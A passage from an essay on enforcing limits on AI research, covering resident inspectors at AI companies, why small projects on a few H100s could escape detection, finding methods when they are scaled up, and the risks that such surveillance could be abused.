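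Auditors inside the companies could see more. The United States has kept resident inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978, and Scher suggests a similar arrangement for high-risk AI organisations. The blogger Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies are voluntarily letting evaluators in but not giving them the full employee-like access they had promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Auditors would need to read the logs of research agents to enforce the suggested condition on scope training, because that condition depends on how much supervision people still provide.

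None of these checks would detect a small project on unmonitored chips. About half of the innovations in the investigation Scher cites needed fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ operations. Eight H100s can do that many in about a day and a half. The earlier estimate for calibration training on a model with 7 billion weights was only about a quarter of 10²¹ operations, so a team could develop a new reliability or capability method without inspectors being able to detect it. Scher knows of no mechanism that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s.

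Inspectors have a better chance of detecting restricted research when someone tries to use the result at a larger scale. A developer that worked out a method in secret would still want a large cluster for frontier training, and a review of the code there could reveal the method. Detecting the small-scale work itself would depend on people. Scher considers whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering the most effective ways to find hidden projects, and also discusses interviews, search warrants and sting operations.

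He warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Carlsmith thinks that the surveillance needed to be highly confident that no hidden projects exist would quickly become "extremely scary". A wider definition of restricted research would put more people under that surveillance. If the agency leaves frozen-model estimators and customer-service scaffolds outside the boundary, it can spend its inspectors' time on the few developers that train frontier models and run research agents.
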